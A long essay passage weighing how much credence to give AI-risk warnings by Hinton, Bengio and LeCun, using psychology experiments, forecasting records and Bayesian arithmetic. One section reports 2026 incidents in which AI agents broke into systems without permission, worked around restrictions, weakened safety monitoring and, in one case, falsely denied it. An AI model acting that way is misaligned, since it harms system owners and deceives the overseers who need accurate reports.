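Geologists reversed the pattern. Peter Messeri (1988) studied 96 North American earth scientists. Those who had accepted by 1963 that continents move, when most of the profession still thought the idea absurd, were on average nineteen years further into their careers than those who had not. *Does literature evolve one funeral at a time?* suggests that older scholars' job security let them accept an unorthodox view. Younger geologists caught up once the evidence made the theory respectable. So the freedom that comes with seniority may affect what scientists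 are willing to believe as well as what they are willing to say.

Success may matter more than age. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025) traced more than 5,000 machine learning researchers through the arrival of deep learning after 2012. Those who had done well under the older statistical methods were slower to switch, and researchers who stuck closely to their earlier topics published more papers but had less impact. Hinton and LeCun were on the winning side of that change, but their success as established figures might now make them slow to notice the next one. This is a reason to watch both, though Hinton did at least abandon a belief he had held for most of his career.

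### Fame and forecasting

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has the best evidence on whether famous experts forecast well. Over about twenty years, he asked 284 people who made their living commenting on politics and economics to forecast events such as whether a country's government would fall. They gave probabilities, typically for three possible outcomes, so he could check whether things they called 70 per cent likely happened about 70 per cent of the time. *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports the results, which cover 82,361 forecasts according to the *Journal of Accountancy*.

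Tetlock's experts averaged 12 years' experience and barely beat a rule that gives every outcome a 33 per cent chance, though they did beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, according to *Expert Political judgment* on the Jason Collins blog. In a passage quoted by Marquette University Law School, Tetlock wrote that it made "virtually no difference" whether they had "many or few years of experience". Menand notes in *Everybody’s an Expert* that experts in demand were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

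Tetlock partly blames the media for famous forecasters' overconfidence. In *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, he told Knowledge at Wharton that an expert who wants attention should not be "diffident". If reporters prefer people who sound sure, famous forecasters will be overconfident even if fame doesn't change anyone's judgment.

Tetlock's result only partly applies to Hinton. Tetlock's experts were forecasting politics, and many became known for their forecasts, while Hinton became famous for building something that worked. But reporters still choose which of his remarks to repeat. In 2016 he also compared radiologists to a cartoon coyote that has run off a cliff and hasn't looked down, and this comparison was repeated more widely than his remark that "it might be 10 years".

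### Senior scientists who reassured

Age and eminence alone don't make scientists reliable about danger, because eminent older scientists have also given mistaken reassurances. The most famous example is Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. In September 1933, at 62, he told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He was right about the methods he knew. Physicists were firing charged particles at nuclei, most of the particles missed, and the experiments used far more energy than they released. But his colleague James Chadwick had discovered the neutron the year before. A neutron has no charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it. Leo Szilard read about the speech in the newspaper and within weeks had thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

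Rutherford understood the existing technology as well as anyone alive, but he failed to foresee where it was heading because someone else found a different method. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford was less sure in private, and had told a senior British official that nuclear research might one day matter to the country's defence. If so, his public reassurance was a worse guide to the technology's future than his private opinion.

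The physicists who cast doubt on climate science knew less about their subject. In 1989 Frederick Seitz, William Nierenberg and Robert Jastrow, all distinguished and over 60, published a report through the George C. Marshall Institute, a think tank they had founded. They suggested that changes in the Sun could explain much of the warming so far, and that a quieter Sun might offset future warming. The ten years to 2024 were the warmest on record. Nierenberg had at least chaired a national review of climate research. Ivar Giaever, who won a Nobel Prize for work on superconductors, told an audience in 2012 that he had spent perhaps half a day on Google looking into global warming. At 83 he had nothing to lose by speaking, but he was speaking well outside his own field.

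These are notorious cases, and people forget reassurances that turned out to be mostly true, such as James Watson's about recombinant DNA.

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned this kind of history into a rule in 1962: when a distinguished but elderly scientist says that something is possible, he is almost certainly right, and when he says it is impossible, he is very probably wrong. (Clarke was partly joking, since he defined "elderly" in physics as over thirty.) Nintil suggests the rule holds because veterans judge by familiar patterns, which works well until something new doesn't fit.

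Clarke's rule supports a warning only as a claim that a disaster is possible. That is a very weak claim, since a disaster with a one in a million chance is possible too. Hinton being right that takeover *could* happen is not enough reason to reorganize an industry. The rule also gives different answers depending on how people phrase their claims. Hinton thinks people will be unable to control a much more intelligent system, which is a claim of impossibility, so by the rule he is probably wrong. LeCun says engineers can build AI that stays within its guardrails, so he is almost certainly right. But LeCun also called a takeover "preposterously ridiculous", and by the rule he is probably wrong about that.

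### The sceptics' record

Some of LeCun's forecasts are precise enough to check. In January 2022 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. He said even a "GPT-5000" would not learn this. Within about a year, OpenAI's models were answering such questions correctly.

In 2023 he offered a mathematical argument that language models were doomed. They write one small piece of text at a time. If each piece has a chance *e* of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of *n* pieces is correct is

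*P* = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If a model gets one piece in a thousand wrong, an answer 10,000 pieces long has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of containing no errors. The arithmetic is right, but the argument assumes that a model can't notice a mistake and correct it. Developers have since trained models to check their work and try again. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, and the next day the proof was in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that long chains of reasoning must fail.

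Gary Marcus said in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He also listed tasks he thought AI would still be unable to do in 2029, including turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI seems to have managed that task about three years before then.

LeCun's broader point about the physical world has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues at Google, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try, but visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text.

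Hinton also used to underestimate how quickly AI would improve. Until shortly before he left Google, he thought AI that could outsmart people was 30 to 50 years away. In October 2023 he said AI might reason better than people within five years, and in parts of mathematics it already does. Jensen Huang's complaint that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is therefore unfair. Both pioneers mostly erred by underestimating what language models could do, while Hinton's radiology forecast failed because he overestimated how quickly a profession would change. These few forecasts can't prove much, but they fit the idea that builders know more about machines than about institutions.

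### What AI agents did in 2026

In 2023 Hinton and Bengio warned that people might lose control of AI. In several cases in 2026, including the break-in at Hugging Face, AI agents entered computers they had no permission to use.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four others. The company was testing its Claude models' hacking skills and had told them they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake connected them to the real internet. The models broke into outside systems, and one uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Anthropic concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment. In October, the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* added cases of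 unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by the middle of October, according to Fortune. One agent had breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June. Later in October, ABC News reported two more cases. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

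These reports support the technical part of the 2023 warnings quite well, because they show the same pattern as the Hugging Face break-in in more models and companies. The false denial is the most worrying detail, because people can't supervise an agent that misreports what it has done.

In the reports, Anthropic's models were doing what they had been asked to do, but in the wrong place. The reports don't show agents seeking power for its own sake or trying to keep it, and they don't test Hinton's claim that an off switch would fail against a much smarter AI. After its October findings, Anthropic simply suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

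LeCun could read the same incidents as support for his comparison with jet engines, since engineers found the faults, published them and changed their procedures. But the humans were not especially quick; the Australian government didn't hear about the June breach until September. Nineteen cases could be alarming or trivial, depending on how many million times the agents ran without trouble. The companies would have to publish that number too to show whether the problem is shrinking as the models improve.

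## Regret, credit and speaking against one's own work

Few people can check what Hinton says about neural networks, so many judge him partly by what he seems to gain or lose by saying it. A pioneer who says his life's work may end in disaster appears to be making a statement against interest, meaning a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it. Listeners tend to trust him more as a result.

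American federal courts usually exclude second-hand statements. They make an exception if the speaker can't testify and the statement was so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. Shame and ridicule don't count as damage under the federal rule, though they do in some states, including California. Hinton's warning would probably fail the federal test, since he mainly risked his reputation.

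### What the experiments found

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams ran the classic experiment on arguing against one's own interest in 1966. Participants read an interview in which either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal discussed whether prosecutors should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anybody when he argued for weaker prosecutors, which was in his own interest. When he argued for stronger ones, he was about as persuasive as the prosecutor. A textbook chapter in Rozenberg Quarterly uses him to illustrate that people trust speakers who have nothing to gain. But the experiment was about how somebody with very little credibility can gain some. Hinton already had plenty, so speaking against his own work may have added less.

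Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken published an experiment in 1978 on why the effect occurs. Wood (1978) describes the set-up in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*. Participants read about a town whose main company was polluting a river. The company could change its waste disposal quickly and risk financial trouble, or change slowly and risk ruining the river for good. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech in favour of protecting the river. Some participants learned that he had ties to environmental groups, and others that he had ties to industry. The researchers also varied whether he spoke to company workers or to environmentalists and businesspeople who depended on tourism.

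The speech was less persuasive when the lawyer said what participants expected. If his position matched his background, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts, which the researchers called a knowledge bias. If it matched what his audience wanted to hear, they suspected him of not saying what he really thought, which the researchers called a reporting bias. When his position went against his background or his audience's views, they were more willing to believe that the facts had persuaded him.

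Hinton defied both expectations in May 2023. Fifty years of work on neural networks might well have given him a favorable view of them, and Google had been paying him for the previous ten. But the persuasiveness he gained by defying expectations should fade, because he is now famous for warning about AI and people who invite him to speak expect a warning. The logic of the experiment implies that he would be more persuasive today if he said he had stopped worrying.

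The other evidence from that period mostly supports the theory. Wood lists nine earlier studies that broadly fit it. One exception is a 1968 study by Koeske and Crano, in which a speaker who said the expected thing seemed slightly less credible than someone the participants knew nothing about, but was just as persuasive. Wood also expected the effect to fail when a speaker's position is very far from the listeners' own, because they won't attribute it to the facts, however surprising it is coming from that speaker. This could apply to warnings of human extinction, which are far from what many people believe.

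A more recent experiment raises doubts about whether the speaker's credibility is what matters. Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmentalist who had campaigned against genetically modified crops and then changed his mind. In one he only praised the crops. In another he listed his old objections and called them myths. In the longest, he also explained how he changed his mind. He had noticed that he trusted scientists about the climate but not about crops, and had gone back to read the research.

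Viewers of the two conversion videos rated Lynas's arguments as stronger, by 0.28 points on a seven-point scale, and this made their attitudes to the crops slightly more favourable. On the team's attitude scale, the perceived strength of his arguments accounted for an effect of 0.15, and his credibility accounted for about 0.01. Hearing how he had changed his mind made no further difference.

This is evidence against the idea that audiences reward speakers for confessions that could hurt them, but the test isn't very precise. In both conversion videos Lynas also rebutted common objections to the crops, which he didn't do in the plain one, and rebutting objections usually makes a speaker more persuasive anyway. In addition, 54 per cent of the people who saw the plain video thought he had changed his mind. They may have guessed it from the title card, which introduced him as the author of two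 books on climate change. If so, many people in the comparison group were already giving him credit for breaking with his own side.

Lynas also moved from opposing a technology to supporting it, and Lyons and colleagues caution that the opposite change might work differently. They mention an older experiment that is closer to the case of a scientist who warns about a technology they built. Levine and Valle (1975) found that audiences for a message against alcohol preferred a reformed alcoholic to a lifelong teetotaller.

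No published experiment seems to have given people the same warning about AI from different speakers, such as a builder, an outside academic and a junior employee. Researchers have compared a scientist with a journalist as the source of messages about AI's effect on the environment, but neither was a builder warning about his own work. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested AI messages with different themes on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize them, and messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. A famous messenger might overcome that disadvantage, but the test can't show whether one would.

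A warning can evidently sway newcomers even when it doesn't come from someone who built the technology. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard event centred on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose authors did not invent deep learning. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the risk rose from 50 to 70 per cent. Of those who knew little about the subject, 60 per cent raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20 per cent lowered them. There was no comparison group, and nobody checked whether the changes lasted.

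### What a warning costs and what it brings

A builder who warns about his own technology risks, above all, the worth of his life's work. If people come to think of deep learning as a disaster, they will remember Hinton as one of the people who caused it. He could also lose money, because he has invested in AI companies and strict regulation would presumably make them less valuable.

These losses are real, but Hinton has suffered very little from them so far. He made his first fortune from AI in 2013, when Google bought his company for $44 million. In *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023), Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, responds to the warning by thanking Hinton for "foundational breakthroughs" and a decade of contributions. Hinton won the Nobel Prize seventeen months later. Kate Adamala's loss is more definite, since she gave up her own work towards a mirror cell,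 which she could have pursued for years.

A builder can also benefit from giving a warning. Reporters call, ministers listen, and people who distrust the industry admire him for breaking with it. Whittaker had this admiration in mind when she accused Hinton of seeking redemption late and with little sacrifice. The warning also implies that his work was momentous. If deep learning could end human history, its inventors did something more important than almost any scientist before them. Calling the technology a disappointment would be harder on a pioneer's pride, and Hinton strongly resists people who say anything like that.

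A wish to seem important might lead someone who helped build AI to exaggerate how powerful it will be, but it doesn't explain why they would warn about it rather than boast. Hinton could have seemed just as important by promising that AI would cure cancer, and he would have kept more of his friends in the industry.

LeCun is a useful comparison because he spoke both for and against his employer's interests. Calling the fear of a takeover ridiculous was convenient for Meta, where he worked at the time, but his claim that language models would never reach human-level intelligence disparaged a technology on which Meta was spending billions. Anyone who trusts Hinton for speaking against his own side should, for consistency, have given LeCun some credit for the second claim. Yet some of LeCun's worst predictions were about the limits of language models, including the one about "GPT-5000".

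### Von Neumann's remark

The mathematician John von Neumann, who helped design the explosive mechanism of the plutonium bomb, suspected pride in some expressions of guilt. His friend Stanislaw Ulam recalls in his memoir, *Adventures of a Mathematician* (1976), that von Neumann used to say, "Some people profess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The remark appears in a passage about Oppenheimer. Ulam thought Oppenheimer might have exaggerated his own role when he saw himself as a destroyer of worlds. The version that circulates online, as in Quotewise's *Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin*, has "confess" instead of "profess" and gives no source.

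In other accounts, the remark was a reply to Oppenheimer's lecture at MIT in November 1947, when he was 43, in which he said that, in some crude sense, "the physicists have known sin". Oppenheimer was the target in both versions, though Ulam was writing nearly twenty years after von Neumann's death. The remark wasn't an enemy's insult, since von Neumann testified for Oppenheimer at the 1954 hearing and, as the historian Barton Bernstein notes in Physics Today, stayed on good terms with both Oppenheimer and Teller.

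Von Neumann had a point. Bernstein writes that Oppenheimer often said he didn't want to be known as the father of the atomic bomb, but was also frequently proud of his major part in making it. Oppenheimer came close to conceding von Neumann's point. In a recorded interview years after the lecture, he said the sin he had meant was pride, not the deaths the bomb caused, because the physicists had changed the course of history and thought they knew what was good for people.

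Teller made a similar accusation in an interview with the Academy of Achievement, where he called a remark of Oppenheimer's "a remarkable example of the conceit of scientists", who imagine that they create something new when they only find what is already there. The accusation was odd because Teller himself refused to share credit for the hydrogen bomb. Bernstein thinks Teller and Oppenheimer were more alike than their admirers admit, and suggests that Teller could disclaim the title of father of the hydrogen bomb and still enjoy it.

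Vanity about having built the bomb would not make Oppenheimer's fear of it insincere or mistaken. He spent much of the following year and many others arguing for international control of nuclear weapons.

### Regret, guilt and responsibility

Regret is the wish that something had turned out differently. Guilt adds the belief that one did wrong. Responsibility is more a duty than a feeling. Someone can accept responsibility for dealing with the consequences of a decision they still think was right.

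Journalists often treat regret, credit and speaking against one's own work as the same thing. In 1948, Time reported a lecture by Oppenheimer as a frank admission of science's "sense of guilt". But in the passage it quoted, he wrote of "a legacy of concern" and a "troubled sense of responsibility", and didn't say that building the bomb had been wrong. In Tokyo in 1960, he told reporters that he didn't regret having had something to do with the bomb's technical success, though he didn't pretend to feel good about it.

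Rickover separated regret, credit and speaking against his own work more bluntly. In May 1982, four months after his testimony to Congress, he gave a public lecture in New York. According to the Carnegie Council's page for the *Morgenthau Lecture* (Rickover, 1982), someone asked him about his responsibility and whether he had any regrets. "I do not have regrets," he answered. He believed that he had helped preserve the peace, that Congress had approved the work, and that other countries were already developing nuclear technology. This fits his January testimony, in which he called the ships a necessary evil. Quoting only "I would sink them all" makes him sound much more penitent than he was.

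Retellings have also exaggerated Hinton's regret. The New York Times reported in May 2023 that a part of him regretted his life's work. Prakash's article, published the same day, carried the unqualified headline claim that he "regrets his life's work". When Hinton won the Nobel Prize in October 2024, he distinguished two kinds of regret, saying that he did not feel guilty of doing something he knew he shouldn't do, but did regret something he would do again in the same circumstances that may turn out badly.

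Geoffrey Hinton told the New York Times that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have." This seems hard to reconcile with regret, because if the technology was coming anyway, his choice made no difference and he seems to have nothing to wish undone.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels something that a bystander doesn't, because he was the one driving, and we would think less of him if he shrugged it off. Williams called this "agent-regret". It depends on what someone did, whether or not they did wrong or could have prevented the harm. Hinton can therefore think that somebody else would have developed deep learning and still be sorry that it was him. But he can't consistently accept that excuse entirely and also believe that he could have saved the world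 by choosing another career.

The excuse is partly true. Several researchers worked out versions of backpropagation independently, and in 2011 a Swiss group was already winning image-recognition contests with neural networks, a year before Hinton and his students built theirs. But for decades very few people worked on such networks, so each had more influence on the timing than a researcher in a crowded field would. Without Hinton, deep learning might have come a few years later, which matters if he is right that people need more time to learn how to control AI.

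The excuse also reduces Hinton's credit as much as his blame. If someone else would have done the work anyway, he doesn't deserve much praise for it. Teller's view that scientists only find what is already there has the same consequence. Hinton did at least call it an excuse. He used to give a different one when people asked how he could work on something dangerous, paraphrasing Oppenheimer's line that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. By 2023, according to the New York Times, he no longer said that.

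### How motive can delay a warning

People who build a technology have strong reasons not to notice its dangers, though suspicion about motive usually falls on those who warn. In the 2023 essay in which he objected to the BBC's headline, Bengio wrote that researchers find it hard to accept that their work might do great harm, because they think of it as good for humanity and much of their identity depends on it. He includes himself, as he had come across the arguments about losing control of AI years before ChatGPT but hadn't taken them to heart.

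Bengio's account is plausible, and is itself a statement against interest, since he admits to poor judgement about the subject he knows best. If he is right, builders will tend to warn later than the evidence justifies, and a builder who does warn has probably had to overcome some reluctance. His account would also help explain why Hinton and Bengio both changed their minds only after seeing what the latest models could do, although other people had been making the general argument for years.

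This explanation is easy to misuse, though. Anyone can say that a colleague who isn't worried is protecting his self-image, and the colleague has no obvious way to answer. LeCun has given detailed reasons for thinking that engineers can make AI safe, and they are no weaker because he would be unhappy if they were wrong. Bengio is also recalling his earlier thinking after changing his mind, which is when people are most likely to see their old opinion as a kind of blindness. The simpler explanation is that in 2019 the models were poor and most researchers reasonably thought the problem was far off.

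### Growing old and thinking about posterity

The psychologist Erik Erikson offered a theory of why people might worry about the future more as they age. In *Childhood and Society* (1950) he divided life into eight stages, each with its own central conflict. In the seventh, adults either develop what he called generativity, a concern for establishing and guiding the next generation, or stagnate. In the last, they look back and accept the life they have had or despair of it.

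The late warnings can be read as expressions of what Erikson called generativity, a concern for the next generation. Bengio says he thought about his grandson's future, and Rotblat at 87 wanted young scientists to take an oath. But Erikson placed generativity in middle age, roughly from 40 to 65. Dan McAdams and colleagues tested this in 1993 on 152 adults in their twenties, around 40 and around 70, and found some support for a peak in the middle group. The theory therefore fits Berg at 48 and Bengio at 59 better than Hinton at 75.

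Erikson's last stage is even less help, because it would explain Rotblat and Teller equally well. Someone who needs to accept the life he has had might warn people to put things right, or he might defend his work to the end. Teller was 74 when he urged Reagan to build missile defences, and he too could say that he was protecting later generations.

The evidence for applying it to individuals is weaker still. McAdams's team compared the averages of three groups at a single time, so some of the differences may be due to when the participants were born rather than their age. Nobody has measured generativity in the scientists discussed here, before or after they spoke out. Outsiders have only a few interview remarks, which the scientists chose to make and reporters chose to print.

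### Motive and truth

The distinction between reporting bias and knowledge bias helps show what we can infer from a speaker's motives. If he loses something by giving a warning, that is a reason to think he believes it, but little reason to think his belief is well founded, as the case of Linus Pauling and vitamin C shows. Few people seriously doubt Hinton's sincerity, so further evidence of it, such as what he gave up at Google, is almost no help in judging whether AI will escape human control.

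How much a speaker's motive matters also depends on what people must take on trust. Researchers can test Hinton's argument about sub-goals whatever he hoped to gain by making it. But a listener who accepts his 10 to 20 per cent figure relies on his judgement, and a reader of an anonymous employee's account relies on the employee's honesty. In both cases, it is worth asking what the speaker wants and how that might have affected the claim, including whether it led them to understate the danger.

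## How far one warning should change a listener's mind

A warning is good evidence of danger if scientists give such warnings much more often when the danger is real than when it isn't. The likelihood ratio measures this by dividing the probability of a warning if the technology is dangerous by the probability of a warning if it is harmless. If scientists would warn just as readily about a harmless technology, the ratio is 1 and a listener learns nothing from the warning.

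The numbers in the example below are illustrative. Nobody has measured them for nuclear weapons, recombinant DNA or AI, but they help show which facts about a speaker matter.

### A junior and a retiree

Suppose a scientist who works on a technology privately worries about it with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.2 if it isn't. A worried junior scientist warns publicly with probability 0.05, and a worried retiree with probability 0.5. For now, assume scientists who aren't worried never warn.

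The junior then warns with probability 0.03 (0.6 × 0.05) if the danger is real and 0.01 (0.2 × 0.05) if it isn't. For the retiree the figures are 0.30 and 0.10. The likelihood ratio is 3 in both cases. If *s* is the chance that a worried scientist speaks, then

ratio = (0.6 × *s*) / (0.2 × *s*) = 3

and *s* cancels out. Being free to speak makes the retiree ten times as likely to warn, but it doesn't make the warning any more believable.

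To use the ratio, a listener turns a starting probability into odds and multiplies. Ten per cent is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying by 3 gives 3 to 9, which is 25 per cent. Someone who started at 0.1 per cent would only reach 0.3 per cent, so two people can respond equally sensibly to the same warning and still disagree a lot. (Anyone whose 10 per cent came from Hinton in the first place shouldn't multiply it when Hinton warns again, because that counts him twice.)

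### What silence tells a listener

A scientist's freedom to speak matters much more when interpreting silence than when interpreting a warning. The junior stays silent with probability 0.97 if the danger is real and 0.99 if it isn't, a ratio of about 0.98. A listener who thinks the danger is 10 per cent likely should therefore lower that estimate only to 9.8 per cent. The retiree's probabilities are 0.70 and 0.90, a ratio of about 0.78, which lowers the estimate to 8 per cent. One retiree's silence is still weak evidence, but the silence of twenty who had judged the matter separately would lower the estimate from 10 per cent to below 0.1 per cent, compared with about 7 per cent for twenty juniors.

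In *If that were true I would have heard about it by now* (2011), the philosopher Sanford Goldberg accepts that this kind of reasoning is often sound. A fan who has heard nothing about a team trading its star player can reasonably assume the player is still on the team. But in a column for the Illinois Times, Goldberg describes a friend who denied that extreme world poverty had fallen over two decades because he assumed he would have heard about it. It had fallen, but the news had hardly covered it. Silence is evidence only if someone was in a position to know, would have said so, and has had time to say it where the listener would notice.

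When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, he wrote that many executives and senior researchers speak carefully to the press but express fear in private, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026). If he is right, a listener should infer very little from an AI company employee's calm in public.

Hinton's earlier silence is a better example of the retiree's case. By 2018 he was 70, famous and hard to punish, but he wasn't warning about an AI takeover because he thought systems capable of one were decades away. People who treat his 2023 warning as evidence should also give some weight to his earlier silence, as evidence of what he could see then.

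### Warnings from people who aren't worried

Some people might warn without being worried, for attention or a place in history. Suppose an unworried retiree warns with probability 0.1. The probability that a retiree warns is then 0.34 if the danger is real (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1) and 0.18 if it isn't (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1). The ratio of these probabilities is about 1.9, down from 3, so a listener who gave the danger a 10 per cent chance of being real should raise that to about 17 per cent instead of 25.

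A junior's warning is more believable than a retiree's once the listener considers motive, because an unworried junior has little reason to risk a job for attention. If one in a thousand unworried juniors would do so anyway, the likelihood ratio for a junior's warning is still about 2.8, enough to raise a listener's belief from 10 per cent to 24. This supports part of Meredith Whittaker's complaint that the public listened to Hinton after ignoring people who had risked more, although it doesn't show which of them was worried about the right thing.

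Bengio thinks that builders resist seeing the harm in their own work. This reluctance makes a builder's warning stronger evidence only if it suppresses mistaken worries more than correct ones. If it halves the chance of worrying both when the danger is real, from 0.6 to 0.3, and when it isn't, from 0.2 to 0.1, the ratio is still 3 and the warning is no stronger. Reluctance may suppress mistaken worries more, since a builder who hates the conclusion has good reason to look for flaws in it, but the reluctance alone doesn't prove this.

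In *Experts* (2001), a paper on how laypeople can choose between disagreeing specialists, the philosopher Alvin Goldman treats bias as one of the clues they can more easily check. He cites a study of reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug company sponsors. If only one of two experts has such a source of bias, he says, a listener can justifiably prefer the other. But Alexander Guerrero, another philosopher, suggests that often, and perhaps usually, all the experts have one.

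LeCun told Fortune that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push" (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*). His own company is betting on a rival kind of AI. A listener who discounts Hinton's view for vanity should also discount LeCun's for this commercial interest, which would leave most of the difference between their views as it was before.

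### Twenty eminent scientists

So far the listener has picked one scientist in advance and waited to see what that scientist does. The public usually hears about a warning because it was news. Suppose a field has twenty eminent scientists, each of whom warns with probability 0.3 if the danger is real and 0.1 if it isn't, like the retiree before motive came in. Even if there is no danger, the chance that at least one of them warns is

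1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

If the danger is real, the chance that at least one leading scientist will warn about it is over 99.9 per cent. But a warning is almost as likely if the danger isn't real, with a ratio between the two chances of only about 1.14. Learning only that "a leading scientist has warned" therefore raises a listener's estimate that the danger is real from 10 per cent to about 11. The ratio was 3 when the listener had chosen the scientist beforehand.

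It helps to know how many of the twenty warned and how many didn't. Each warner multiplies the odds by 3 and each silent scientist multiplies them by about 0.78. If they all judge independently, the results are:

| Warners out of 20 | Likelihood ratio | A starting 10 per cent becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | Less than 0.1 per cent |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1 per cent |
| 4 | 1.5 | 14 per cent |
| 6 | 22 | 71 per cent |
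| 10 | 4,800 | 99.8 per cent |

If two famous scientists warn about a technology on the news and eighteen others say nothing, a listener should think the technology less likely to be dangerous than before. A harmless technology would produce two warners on average, compared with six for a dangerous one.

Open letters have the same problem on a larger scale. Constantin reports that 400 scientists signed the October 2026 letter on containing AI, which sounds like a lot. At the rates in the example, 400 signatures from 1,000 eligible scientists would be overwhelming evidence, while 400 from 10,000 would be fewer than a harmless technology should produce. (People also fail to sign letters because they never saw them, so the real calculation would be messier.)

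### Colleagues who think alike

The figure of 4,800 depends on the scientists judging independently, which colleagues don't, because they had the same teachers, read the same papers and talk to each other. Suppose the twenty scientists form four groups of five, and everyone in a group always reaches the same conclusion. Ten warners then make up two of the four groups, and the ratio is about 5.4 (3 × 3 × 0.78 × 0.78). A listener who would have been 99.8 per cent confident should then be only 38 per cent confident.

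Goldman shows why with a short piece of probability. When two experts, X and Y, both believe a claim *H*, the ratio for the pair is

[P(X believes | *H*) / P(X believes | not *H*)] × [P(Y believes | X believes, *H*) / P(Y believes | X believes, not *H*)]

The factor before the multiplication sign is the strength of X's opinion alone, and the factor after it is what Y's agreement adds. If Y follows X 80 per cent of the time whether or not *H* is true, Y's factor is 0.8 / 0.8, which is 1, so Y's agreement adds nothing. The factor is also 1 if Y follows X only 40 per cent of the time in both cases. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong.

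Many people's opinions can count as one even if nobody copied anybody else. In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett imagines two methods of telling a chick's sex, each 90 per cent reliable. One woman uses a method based on how chickens move their heads, and millions of other people use one based on how chickens strut. She says a particular chicken is female, and they all say it is male. If nobody ever misapplies either method, an onlooker should think the two answers about equally likely, because the millions are all reporting the result of one test. Barnett's rule is to ask how predictable the agreement was in advance. If you could have predicted the other opinions with certainty from one of them, together they count as one opinion.

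In *When experts disagree*, David Coady replies that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. Jennifer Lackey, whose objections Barnett discusses, points out that a follower may have checked the leader's reasoning, or at least the leader's reliability, before following, which gives the follower's agreement some weight. For example, when Hinton adopted Paul Christiano's shorter timeline, he added little independent evidence about it but gave outsiders a reason to think Christiano worth hearing. Goldman can accept this, since he allows that someone who tests the leader's reasons adds evidence. His algebra is right about blind followers, but how many scientists follow blindly is a factual question that algebra can't settle.

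Independence between experts isn't automatically good either. The philosopher Finnur Dellsén offered a proof that agreement among experts is more reliable when they are more independent. In *The Value of Independence between Experts* (2024), Jack Wright points out that the proof assumes more and less independent groups are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. Assuming instead that they are equally likely to agree when it is false would reverse the result. Wright thinks the benefit comes from variety, because people with different skills notice different mistakes. Ten identical experts who each decide alone are more like one person checking the same evidence ten times. For a warning about AI takeover, a security specialist who agreed with Hinton after trying to refute his argument would therefore add more support than another neural network researcher.

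### Two laureates against one

Hinton and Bengio are deeply worried about AI, while LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, has "zero concerns" even about the recent incidents with rogue agents. Three people are a small sample, but this one is slightly better than most because the award committee chose them for their work on neural networks, before any of them had become known for warning about an AI takeover.

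In the example, the split among Hinton, Bengio and LeCun does little to settle whether the danger is real. A scientist is unworried with probability 0.4 if the danger is real and 0.8 if it isn't, so LeCun's reassurance, if sincere, has a likelihood ratio of 0.5. If Hinton and Bengio count as two independent warners, each with a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 3 × 3 × 0.5, or 4.5, which raises the listener's estimate of the danger from 10 per cent to 33. If they count as one, because they talk to each other and changed their minds within months over the same new models, the estimate rises only to 14 per cent. If that one warning is also discounted for motive, the estimate ends up just below 10 per cent.

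The three scientists' judgments are probably partly independent. LeCun did postdoctoral research with Hinton and worked with Bengio at Bell Labs, yet he disagrees with both, so their training didn't force all three to one conclusion. Hinton's main reason for changing his mind, that digital copies can share what they learn, was also his own. Still, the range of reasonable changes in belief is wide. A listener with no other evidence should perhaps become somewhat more worried on learning that Hinton and Bengio have warned about AI and LeCun disagrees, but shouldn't give the change a precise number.

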